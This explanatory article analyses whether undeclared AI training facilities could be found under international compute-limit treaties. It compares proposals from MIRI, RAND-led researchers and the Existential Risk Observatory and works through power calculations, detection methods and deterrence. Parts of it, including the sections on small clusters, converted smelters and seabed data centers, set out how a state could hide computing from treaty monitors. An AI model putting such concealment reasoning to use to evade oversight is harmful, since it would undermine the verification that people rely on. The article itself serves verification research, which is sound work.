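# Can hidden AI training facilities be detected as computing limits fall?

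## From a computing limit to the size of a hidden facility

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the computing used to train an AI system. Computing is a practical thing to cap because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable systems, nobody can yet predict with confidence what a new system will be able to do, and inspectors can count computing. A cap would achieve little if a government or company could train in secret at an undeclared site, so much of the debate over these agreements is about whether anyone could find such a site.

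Whether a hidden AI training facility can be detected depends heavily on its size. The largest known AI data center has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. A site like that would be much harder to hide than a few racks of chips in a warehouse. The computing limit in an agreement determines how large a facility a violator would need, and a short calculation converts the limit into that size.

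### Training, chips and heat

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During a training run, computers repeatedly pass examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the parameters slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the run. The speed of a chip or group of chips is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

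A single chip is far too slow for the runs that these agreements aim to stop. An H100, working at a realistic pace, would need about 79 years to perform 10^24 operations. Developers therefore divide the work among hundreds or many thousands of chips running in parallel. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so engineers pack them tightly together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. A cabinet in a data center that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

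Practically all of that electricity turns into heat. Current heats the chips' circuits as it passes through them, and the energy used by fans, pumps and network switches also ends up as heat. A facility that draws 10 megawatts (MW) therefore has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat for as long as the run lasts. Both the power draw and the heat output follow from the number of chips.

### Units, and two corrections

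Facilities contain different chips, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The unit has two definitions. The draft agreement discussed below defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines it as 1.979 x 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and which an H100 handles twice as fast. An H100 counts as one under either definition, but the count can differ for a chip whose speed does not also double with 8-bit numbers.

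Chips in a real training run don't sustain their maximum rated speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of the rated speed they achieve is called utilization, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a rough calculation.

The other correction adds the power used outside the chips, by other server parts, the network, and the building's cooling and lighting. For recent Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for the building, which comes to 2.44 in all. The last factor, called power usage effectiveness, is total facility power divided by the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies.

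### The limits on the table

The strictest of the detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California, that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text led by the United States and China. It has three main limits:

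- Countries must register any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared, monitored facility. (A cluster also counts if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s.)
- Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs prior approval and is subject to monitoring.
- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal. For further training of a model that already exists, the prohibition starts at 10^23.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP, three times the prohibited level. They set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They chose the figure of 16 chips because a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person owns one, and because it is too slow to approach the prohibited level quickly. They calculate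 that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, settings they call realistic but optimistic.

Other proposals set much higher limits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements and found that four name a limit. Besides MIRI's, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them, with speeds converted at 10^15 FLOP/s per H100.

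| Proposal | Prohibited run (FLOP) | Prohibited cluster | Licensed or monitored run (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | none | 10^22 | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

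The proposals prohibit training runs that differ in size by a factor of a thousand, so they disagree widely about what a detector has to find. Their cluster limits narrow the disagreement somewhat. Under the Miotti proposal, the largest legal cluster would need about eight years at 40% utilization to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a violator who wanted to finish sooner would exceed the cluster limit long before the run limit.

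### From operations to megawatts

Take the MIRI prohibition, 10^24 FLOP, and suppose that a violator wants to finish a run of that size in 100 days on H100s.

1. The rated speed of one chip is about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization it delivers 4 x 10^14.
2. Dividing 10^24 by 4 x 10^14 gives 2.5 billion seconds of work for one chip.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 29,000 chip-days.
4. Spread over 100 days, the work occupies about 290 chips.
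5. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the round figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 290 chips draw about 0.3 MW.

Every step is a multiplication or a division, so a limit ten times higher means ten times the chips and ten times the power. In the next table, the comparisons with homes use Epoch AI's figure of about one kilowatt per American home. The comparisons for larger loads come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who list ordinary electricity customers with steady loads of about 0.1, 1 and 10 MW.

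| Run size (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Ordinary load of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 0.003 MW | Three American homes |
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.03 MW | An apartment building with about 30 homes |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | A mid-size commercial building with refrigeration or telecom equipment running day and night |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | More than a large hotel or a single large hospital, less than a big university campus |
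| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | A paper mill or chemical plant |

A secret run at the level MIRI wants to prohibit would need no more electricity than a fairly ordinary commercial building uses. A run at 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the two most permissive proposals, would need 290,000 chips and 290 MW, which would require a major power project.

A facility with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably, performs about 3.5 x 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is 35 times MIRI's prohibited level of 10^24, which the facility would pass on its third day. Under an agreement with a limit of 10^27, 10,000 chips would be too few to matter much.

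These figures could be off because three of the inputs are choices. The first is the length of the run. Seventy-nine chips running for a year could do the same work as the 290. A project that takes years falls behind any rival using better chips or methods, but people looking for hidden facilities can't assume that every violator is in a hurry.

The number of chips needed also depends on number format and utilization. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues made for their 16-chip cluster, each H100 delivers about two and a half times as much computation as in the calculation above, so 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes only about 117 chips. Their treaty text counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. A violator therefore can't halve the official size of a run by switching to shorter numbers, but the switch still lets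 the run finish sooner or use fewer chips.

One kilowatt per chip, by contrast, is low for an H100 facility at full load. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 x 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, which implies about 700 watts for the bare chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a method for estimating the power of chip clusters, uses a multiplier of 1.82 to include the rest of an H100 system, which brings the total to about 1.3 kilowatts. A building overhead of 1.4 raises it to 1.8 kilowatts. However, Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers notes that their average consumption is typically only 60 to 80% of capacity. Given these uncertainties, a 100-day run at MIRI's prohibited level needs somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 MW, which is still within the range of ordinary commercial buildings.

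Under the MIRI text, an undeclared cluster of 17 H100s is already a violation, and it draws about as much power as 17 homes. Finding every such cluster is much harder than finding sites that could complete a prohibited run within a few months. Only the second search matters for the agreement's purpose, provided that violators can't join many small sites into one large run.

### Why the same violation needs less each year

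All of these numbers change over time, first because developers keep finding better algorithms and data that let them get the same capability from fewer operations. An agreement is meant to keep certain capabilities out of reach, and FLOP are only a proxy for them. If the computing needed for a dangerous system falls to a third, the limit has to fall to a third as well, and so does the size of the cluster that inspectors have to worry about. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed falls by this much every year. After one year, a legal run just under 10^24 FLOP would then match what DeepSeek-V3 needed 3 x 10^24 FLOP to achieve.

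Estimates of the rate vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common capability scale and reports a yearly gain at a fixed training budget of 0.1 to 1.6 units, depending on which models are compared, with a median of about 0.4. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress.

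An agreement might itself slow algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training: the move to transformers and a rebalancing of model size against the amount of training data. If so, some of the apparently steady yearly improvement came from ever larger training runs, and a project confined to a few hundred chips would see less of it. This interpretation rests partly on extrapolation, and basing a limit on it would be risky. MIRI proposes restricting algorithmic research directly. Barnett warns that if progress continues unabated, limits on computing will eventually stop working, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

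The second reason is that newer chips do more operations per watt, so the same computing gives off less heat. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of leading chips was improving by about 40% a year, or doubling every two years, and its *AI energy use* still gives that rate.

At a Google site in Nebraska, computing power is projected to grow much faster than electricity use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents, with 237 MW for computing equipment, excluding building overhead. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power would grow about four and a half times while electricity grows by two thirds, so power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. The contrast is greater when the buildings are compared individually, because Epoch AI assigns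 79 MW to each of the five. The additions in the table are the differences between Epoch AI's successive running totals.

| Building | In operation | H100-equivalents added | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

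The last two rows are uncertain because the ground for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty in May 2026, and Epoch AI generally infers a building's chips from what the owner was buying at the time. But the first three buildings alone show a nearly threefold improvement in a little over two years, which is somewhat faster than 40% a year.

As chips become more efficient, a facility can do more computing without becoming easier to detect by its power use. Suppose a method that relies on heat or electricity detects every facility above 10 MW. A facility just below that threshold could hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents if it used chips like those in the first Omaha building. With the chips projected for the fifth building, it could hold about 50,000, enough for 1.7 x 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

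The two trends multiply. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and the power per unit of computing falls by a factor of 1.4, the electricity needed for that capability falls about fourfold a year, and a project that needs 10 MW would need 1 MW roughly 19 months later. That tenfold drop would take a little over two years with the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress (a factor of 2 a year) and about six months with the fastest (a factor of 60). An agreement that tracked every new chip would weaken the hardware trend, because a secret facility could use only chips its owner had set aside beforehand. Algorithmic progress would still reduce the computing needed on those old chips for as long as the research continued.

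## The case that hidden facilities can be found

As violations need less computing, a search that relies on a single trace, such as power draw, can detect fewer of them. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which drafted the 10^24 limit, proposes using many traces at once. It argues that governments seriously worried about AI could combine supplier records, satellite images, electricity data, inspections and informants, and that a large covert project would be hard to hide from all of them. The risk of getting caught would then deter most violators.

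### How MIRI would search

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government first locates the chip clusters on its own territory. Unlike foreigners, it can order owners to report their chips, demand sales records and send in the police. Other members then check that the government has not overlooked or hidden any clusters. This outside check is harder, because a state running a secret project also controls its own police and records.

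Auditors would compare declared clusters with the sales records of chip makers and server vendors. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government program bought its chips through a channel that left records. Analysts would search satellite images for large buildings with electrical substations and unusual heat, and electricity data for sites with unexplained consumption. Intelligence agencies would watch smuggling networks, and members would offer protection and asylum to anyone who reported a hidden site. If any of this evidence led to a building, inspectors would go inside, where racks and cooling equipment make a large data center unmistakable.

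A facility with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 MW, and the transmission lines that carry such loads are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the construction. But a smelter or a desalination plant already has a connection of that size, so a state could convert one into a data center without building new lines. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to confirm that it is still a smelter. By the tenth day of the agreement, inspectors would be investigating all sites with especially high or anomalous power consumption.

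This is practical because relatively few sites use that much electricity and an inspector can quickly tell a smelter from a data center. It would not work for small facilities, because the 290 chips that could complete a prohibited run in 100 days draw about as much power as a mid-size commercial building, and nobody could inspect every such building.

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking on another country. The table gives their ratings for the methods that could expose an undeclared site, assuming each chip uses 1 kilowatt of power.

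| Method | 100,000 H100s (100 MW) | 10,000 (10 MW) | 1,000 (1 MW) | 100 (0.1 MW) | 16 (0.016 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat | no | no |
| Electricity monitoring | very useful | very useful | no | no | no |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Smuggling intelligence | no | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
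| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |

These are judgments, not measured detection rates, but they show how much the search methods change with a facility's size. Above 10,000 chips, searchers can look for the building itself. At 100 chips, satellites and electricity data no longer help, and inspectors have to learn the address from purchase records and from people who disclose it. In their commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues say that finding data centers with 100,000 chips is easy and that 10,000 is probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They concede that their own threshold of 16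 is likely to be challenging.

The deadlines for registering clusters roughly follow how soon each size could complete a prohibited run. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and have a deadline of day 10. A cluster of 100 would take 117 days and has until day 100, while a cluster of 16 would take two years and has until year 2. Clusters of 10,000 or more could pass the limit within about a day, so authorities would have to start monitoring them on the first day. A state that hides a cluster will ignore the deadline, but once the declared clusters are registered, investigators can concentrate on anything the declarations don't explain.

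The draft allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites based on credible information. The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, so removing thousands of chips unnoticed would be hard. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, so investigators need a method that produces few false alarms (innocent buildings flagged as possible hidden facilities). An inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil.

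### The reply to "states would cheat"

In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, MIRI argued that monitoring would make large covert projects hard to hide. It was responding to the common objection that a country such as China would sign the agreement, start a secret project anyway, and never get caught. MIRI said that some chips would escape monitoring, but probably too few to run or scale up a serious effort to build superintelligence. It expects verification to locate the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all chips made after monitoring begins.

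The post's author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, meaning that the chips exist but the verifier can't establish their owner or location. The author adds that nobody knows the real number. Chips wear out, so the stock should shrink over time, although MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

Under that guess, a lot of computing would remain outside the agreement. Even the low end, 10,000 chips in one project, is far more than a prohibited run needs. The high end, 500,000 chips, could perform about 1.7 x 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than the most permissive proposal allows. One violator is unlikely to hold them all, and a site with that many would draw some 500 MW and be among the easiest to find. But the same chips could fill hundreds of facilities with a few hundred or a thousand chips each, and each facility could break the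 limit within months. MIRI's reply is best read as covering projects of roughly 10,000 chips and up, not every facility capable of a prohibited run.

MIRI is not very worried about the remainder, partly because the agreement would also restrict research. A hidden project needs capable researchers as well as chips, and such researchers are scarce. The author guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. Watching 500 known people is much easier than watching every commercial building. MIRI accepts that this would get harder once AI systems can do the research themselves, and that it doesn't yet have a workable definition of the research to restrict.

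MIRI also argues that governments would be motivated to make verification work. The agreement would exist only if world leaders believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, and MIRI thinks such leaders would accept fairly invasive checks and spend billions on better ones if those proved too weak. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint", since a country that couldn't show it was complying would risk the destruction of its AI infrastructure. This is a reasonable account of how frightened governments might behave, but MIRI's optimism depends on that fear. If the signatories were only moderately worried, they would probably settle for weaker inspections and tolerate more doubt.

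MIRI relies mainly on keeping chips away from countries that never join the agreement. Members would also pool their intelligence and respond to a dangerous project first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and then by seizing or disabling hardware. Non-members would have no duty to admit inspectors, so the search there would depend on informants and national technical means, the monitoring that a state can do from outside without the target's consent. A reader of the post on cheating asked how the agreement would stop a wealthy Latin American drug cartel with access to surplus chips. A MIRI team member replied that the problem resembles keeping weapons of mass destruction from such groups, and conceded that it is not trivial.

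### Two related schemes

MIRI's layered approach has a predecessor in Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Peter Barnett, one of its authors, later helped to write MIRI's draft, so the two are not fully separate opinions. The paper describes ten methods and groups them by whose cooperation they need:

- A state can use remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the target's permission.
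- Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the host country's consent.
- Location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves need an agreement on how companies design the hardware.

For each detection method, Wasil and colleagues describe a way to evade it and other methods that could still find the facility. Satellites can miss a concealed data center, for example, but its electricity use may still look unusual. If the operator disguises that use as another industry's, customs records may show a surge of chip imports into the same area. Safety engineers call this combination of imperfect methods a Swiss cheese model, because each slice has holes but a stack of slices may have none that go all the way through.

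Wasil and colleagues claim only moderate confidence. They give no detection probabilities, describe energy monitoring as unproven in practice, and conclude that national technical means are of limited use against a concerted attempt at concealment. They consider inspections more reassuring, provided the suspected country lets the inspectors in.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed scheme, developed by researchers led from RAND, an American policy research organization. It divides verification into four tasks. One is making sure that nobody has an undeclared data center, and the other three concern the use of declared ones. A violator will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at that task. Near-perfect monitoring of declared data centers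 would therefore achieve little if hidden ones were easy to run.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job on its own. Three would use technology to deal with undeclared data centers:

- Chips could refuse to work without authorization.
- Sealed servers could enforce the same rule from outside the chip.
- Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

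The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images, supplier information and inspections for undeclared clusters are only supplements in this scheme, because a violator could evade them or they cover too little. But Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for large sites. The two positions are compatible if satellites find most large facilities but can't prove there are no others.

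Baker and colleagues conclude that governments "could eventually verify compliance". They expect that violators could circumvent most of the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but their reliability is unclear. The whole analysis covers the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. A 2,900-chip facility, which could complete a 10^25 run in 100 days, is roughly at the bottom of that range, and a 290-chip facility is well below it. The analysis therefore does not support the view that the smallest sites that matter under MIRI's limit can be found.

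### Whether weak methods add up

All three schemes assume that several imperfect methods can be reliable together. If n independent methods each find a facility with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 - p)^n, and the chance that at least one finds it is 1 - (1 - p)^n. Independent here means that a miss by one method doesn't change the chance that the others miss. Three methods at 50% have an 87.5% chance of finding the facility. Three methods at 10% have only a 27% chance, and it would take 20 of them to reach about 87.5%.

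Searchers are also more likely to find a facility the longer they look. If the coalition has a 27% chance of finding it each year, independent of other years, the chance of finding it within three years is 61%. Searchers have far less time if a project needs only 100 days to finish its training run.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a single effort at concealment can weaken several methods at once. Suppose a violator's concealment works half the time. When it works, each of three methods has a 10% chance of detecting the facility, and when it fails, each has a 90% chance. Each method still succeeds half the time on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds is the average of 27.1% and 99.9%, or 63.5%. The facility therefore has a 36.5% chance of escaping detection, nearly triple the 12.5% it would have if the methods were independent.

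The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, and describe as "largely independent", have this problem when the facility uses old chips. Chips that a government set aside before the agreement would have no built-in lock, and the usual records tracing them from the factory might be missing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that older clusters would probably have to be found by less technical means before locked chips could offer much assurance. The remaining methods are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, all of which would be less effective against a project with a small, carefully vetted staff.

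Dependence between detection methods can also help the searchers. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a data center from satellites may require specialist contractors, whose employees could then talk. Cheating on the technical layers also requires people to tamper with chips or alter designs, and they could talk too. Avoiding one method therefore increases exposure to another, and the combined chance of detection can be higher than if the methods were independent. This works best against large projects, which need many contractors and employees. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building require less construction to hide and involve fewer people who might reveal them.

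None of the three schemes gives the detection rates needed to tell which effect is larger. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plans a hidden facility and another tries to detect it. These exercises could show which detection methods tend to fail together.

### Deterrence, and the evidence it needs

Verification can work by deterring most violators, even if it wouldn't catch all of them. Suppose a government would gain G from a successful secret project and lose L if caught. If the probability of getting caught is p, cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 - p) x G is greater than p x L. At a 27% chance of detection, a penalty about 2.7 times the gain is enough to remove the expected benefit of cheating. At 10%, the penalty has to be nine times the gain.

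MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which relies on penalties like these, from deterrence by denial, which relies on stopping the project from succeeding. A government has little reason to build a secret data center if it expects others to destroy the site before it produces anything useful. Unlike punishment, denial may come too late if the site is discovered after the run has finished. MIRI also argues more broadly that there is no real gain, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too. A government that accepted this would hardly need deterring. A government that expects to control the system and gain a decisive advantage is harder to deter, because a very large G requires a very large L.

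The probability in this calculation is the chance of being punished, which is lower than the chance of arousing suspicion. If searchers find a lead in 27% of cases but can prove and act on only half of those, the effective probability is 13.5%, and the necessary penalty rises from 2.7 to 6.4 times the gain. Requiring methods to agree also lowers the probability. If a coalition acted only when two of three independent methods pointed to the same site, methods with a 50% chance of detection each would meet that standard half the time, and methods with a 10% chance each would meet it less than 3% of the time. A lead from one weak method could justify an inspection but would be a poor basis for an airstrike.

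Inspections are essential to the deterrence argument because they can turn a weak lead into proof. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows sabotage and military attack as a last resort where there is "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence, and an inspector's report would meet that standard far better than an unusual electricity bill. For ambiguous leads, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of milder responses, from requests for clarification to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. They also note that a verifier could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would lower the standard of proof considerably, because the suspected country would have to clear itself.

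The nuclear precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are mixed. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, so governments sometimes use force against a program they fear. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a weapon. Other countries knew about its program and imposed sanctions, but North Korea continued it.

Enforcement would be hardest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to the agreement. If analysts in one country suspected a site in the other, the host could veto the inspection. The government that asked for it could treat the veto as evidence of guilt, but it would have to decide whether to sanction or attack a nuclear power over a building that no inspector had entered.

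## The case that detection fails first as limits fall

Vetoes, sanctions and airstrikes matter only after somebody has found a suspicious building. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argue that detection will be the first part of an agreement to fail as computing limits fall. They expect governments to be able to control chips in known locations, even in very small clusters, but are much less hopeful about undeclared clusters.

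### Three tasks and their breaking points

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the rule that anyone with enough chips to break the agreement must be under monitoring. Enforcers then have three tasks:

- Prevent misuse of monitored chips, so that no declared facility breaks the agreement.
- Keep new chips inside the system, so that each one goes from the factory to a monitored facility.
- Find hidden capacity, so that no facility above the limit remains unknown.

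The operators of a hidden facility can break the agreement without facing any inspectors, and better monitoring of declared sites would not stop them.

For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the enforcement breaking point, the limit (in FLOP or chips) at which a policy stops being effective. Satellite surveillance has a breaking point because a small enough facility looks like any other building, while a policy that works equally well for large and small facilities has none.

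Existing proposals concentrate on declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals and found fifteen kinds for monitored chips, eleven for new chips and eight for hidden chips. Two of the four proposals that name a limit, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Aguirre, contain none of the policies for hidden chips, although the first does include challenge inspections. Without a way to search for hidden chips, an agreement depends on every owner declaring their chips honestly.

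### Why known chips stay manageable

For declared chips, Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the plan of Scher and colleagues. Owners move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic show what the chips are doing. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the facility switched off and check that it stays off. Switching off works as well for 100 chips as for 100,000. A lower limit brings more owners under the rules, so the method costs more, but it still works. The analysis covers only specialized AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. Older chips without built-in security would need external checks, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether these can cover every case.

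New chips have a similar fallback. Only a few companies can make them, so inspectors can follow each chip from the factory, and governments can halt production if tracking fails. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that part of this would weaken as limits fall, because a factory for simpler chips might be small enough to hide. But that factory would still be larger and easier to find than the computing site it supplied, so the search for computing sites would fail earlier.

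Hidden capacity has no such fallback, since nobody can switch off a facility they haven't found.

The contrast between the tasks is less clear than it appears. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the systems for monitoring and tracking chips as technically sufficient and assume that governments implement them successfully, but they judge search by what existing methods can do. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

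Chip tracking also has to become more accurate as limits fall. A system that tracked 20 million AI chips, roughly today's stock, would have to keep diversion below one chip in 70 to stop a violator from collecting the 290,000 H100s needed for a 10^27 run in 100 days. To stop a violator from collecting the 290 needed for a 10^24 run, it would have to keep diversion below one in 70,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that diversion gets easier when a violator needs fewer chips, but see no particular size at which tracking fails. That seems right, because every chip leaves the factory with a record however few a violator wants, whereas a small facility may have no visible trace.

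### Why searching gets harder twice over

A smaller facility has fewer distinguishing features. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling plant is unusual for a building of that size. At 1,000, it resembles the equipment on a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. A small site also employs fewer people and attracts less publicity, so investigators can learn less from documents and informants.

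A smaller facility also resembles more innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW. A 0.1 MW facility blends in with mid-size commercial electricity customers, and the United States alone has millions of them.

These two effects multiply. If there are N innocent candidates and a method wrongly flags a fraction f of them, it produces N x f false alarms. Take some invented numbers:

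1. For large facilities, suppose there are 1,000 innocent candidates and the method wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors have 10 false alarms to deal with.
2. For small facilities, suppose there are a million candidates. The method wrongly flags 10%, because the real facility is less distinctive. Inspectors now have 100,000 false alarms.

Inspectors could visit ten buildings, but MIRI's draft allows each country to receive only 20 challenge inspections a year. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity data, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. In the example, requiring two independent methods to agree would cut 100,000 false alarms to 10,000. Getting down to ten would take five such methods, and all five would have to detect the real site.

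### What they find at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider four sizes of facility, first assuming that the owner doesn't try to hide it and then assuming that the owner does.

| H100-equivalents | Not deliberately hidden | Deliberately hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody can rule it out |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Nobody can rule it out |
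| 1,000 | Much harder, because cooling and power use resemble those of ordinary businesses | Harder still |
| 100 | No distinctive trace visible from outside | Harder still |

Below 10,000 chips, searchers have to rely more on sales records, building permits, human intelligence and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten think these sources might fill the gap but expect them to produce less as facilities shrink. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, rating sales records and whistleblowers as very useful at every size down to 16 chips. The two papers largely agree about satellites and disagree mainly about records and human sources, but neither offers measured detection rates that could settle the disagreement.

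Koopmanschap and Barten stated the conclusion more strongly in *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing their paper. They wrote that a pause in AI development "seems enforceable" as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though active concealment may raise that number. The paper has drawn little published response. One commenter on LessWrong quoted its warning that hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents remain possible. The commenter also thought monitoring would be harder if a pause still allowed people to use existing models. Allowing such use would mainly complicate monitoring at declared sites, because an undeclared cluster above the registration threshold would break MIRI's agreement whatever it was running.

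The post's warning about concealment deserves more prominence. A government that plans to break a treaty will presumably try to hide the site, so the right-hand column of the table applies to it. The left-hand column describes owners who never thought about concealment, such as a company that failed to register. Against a determined government, the paper supports a claim of reliable detection only above some threshold higher than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and it doesn't establish that threshold. It gives only a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, about a million chips, because that is how many might have no traceable owner. A single hidden cluster could hardly be larger.

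### How far a large facility can hide

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined in detail whether a state could hide a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and use it to train a leading AI model. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many of the common faults require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part by hand.

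Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could build a hidden underwater training site if it accepted high costs and long delays. Searchers would have little chance of detecting the heat of a working site except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would probably need to be within 5 to 20 kilometers of the site, and the hum they picked up could equally come from a ship's generator or a wind farm. The site would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site needs, so analysts could track them all.

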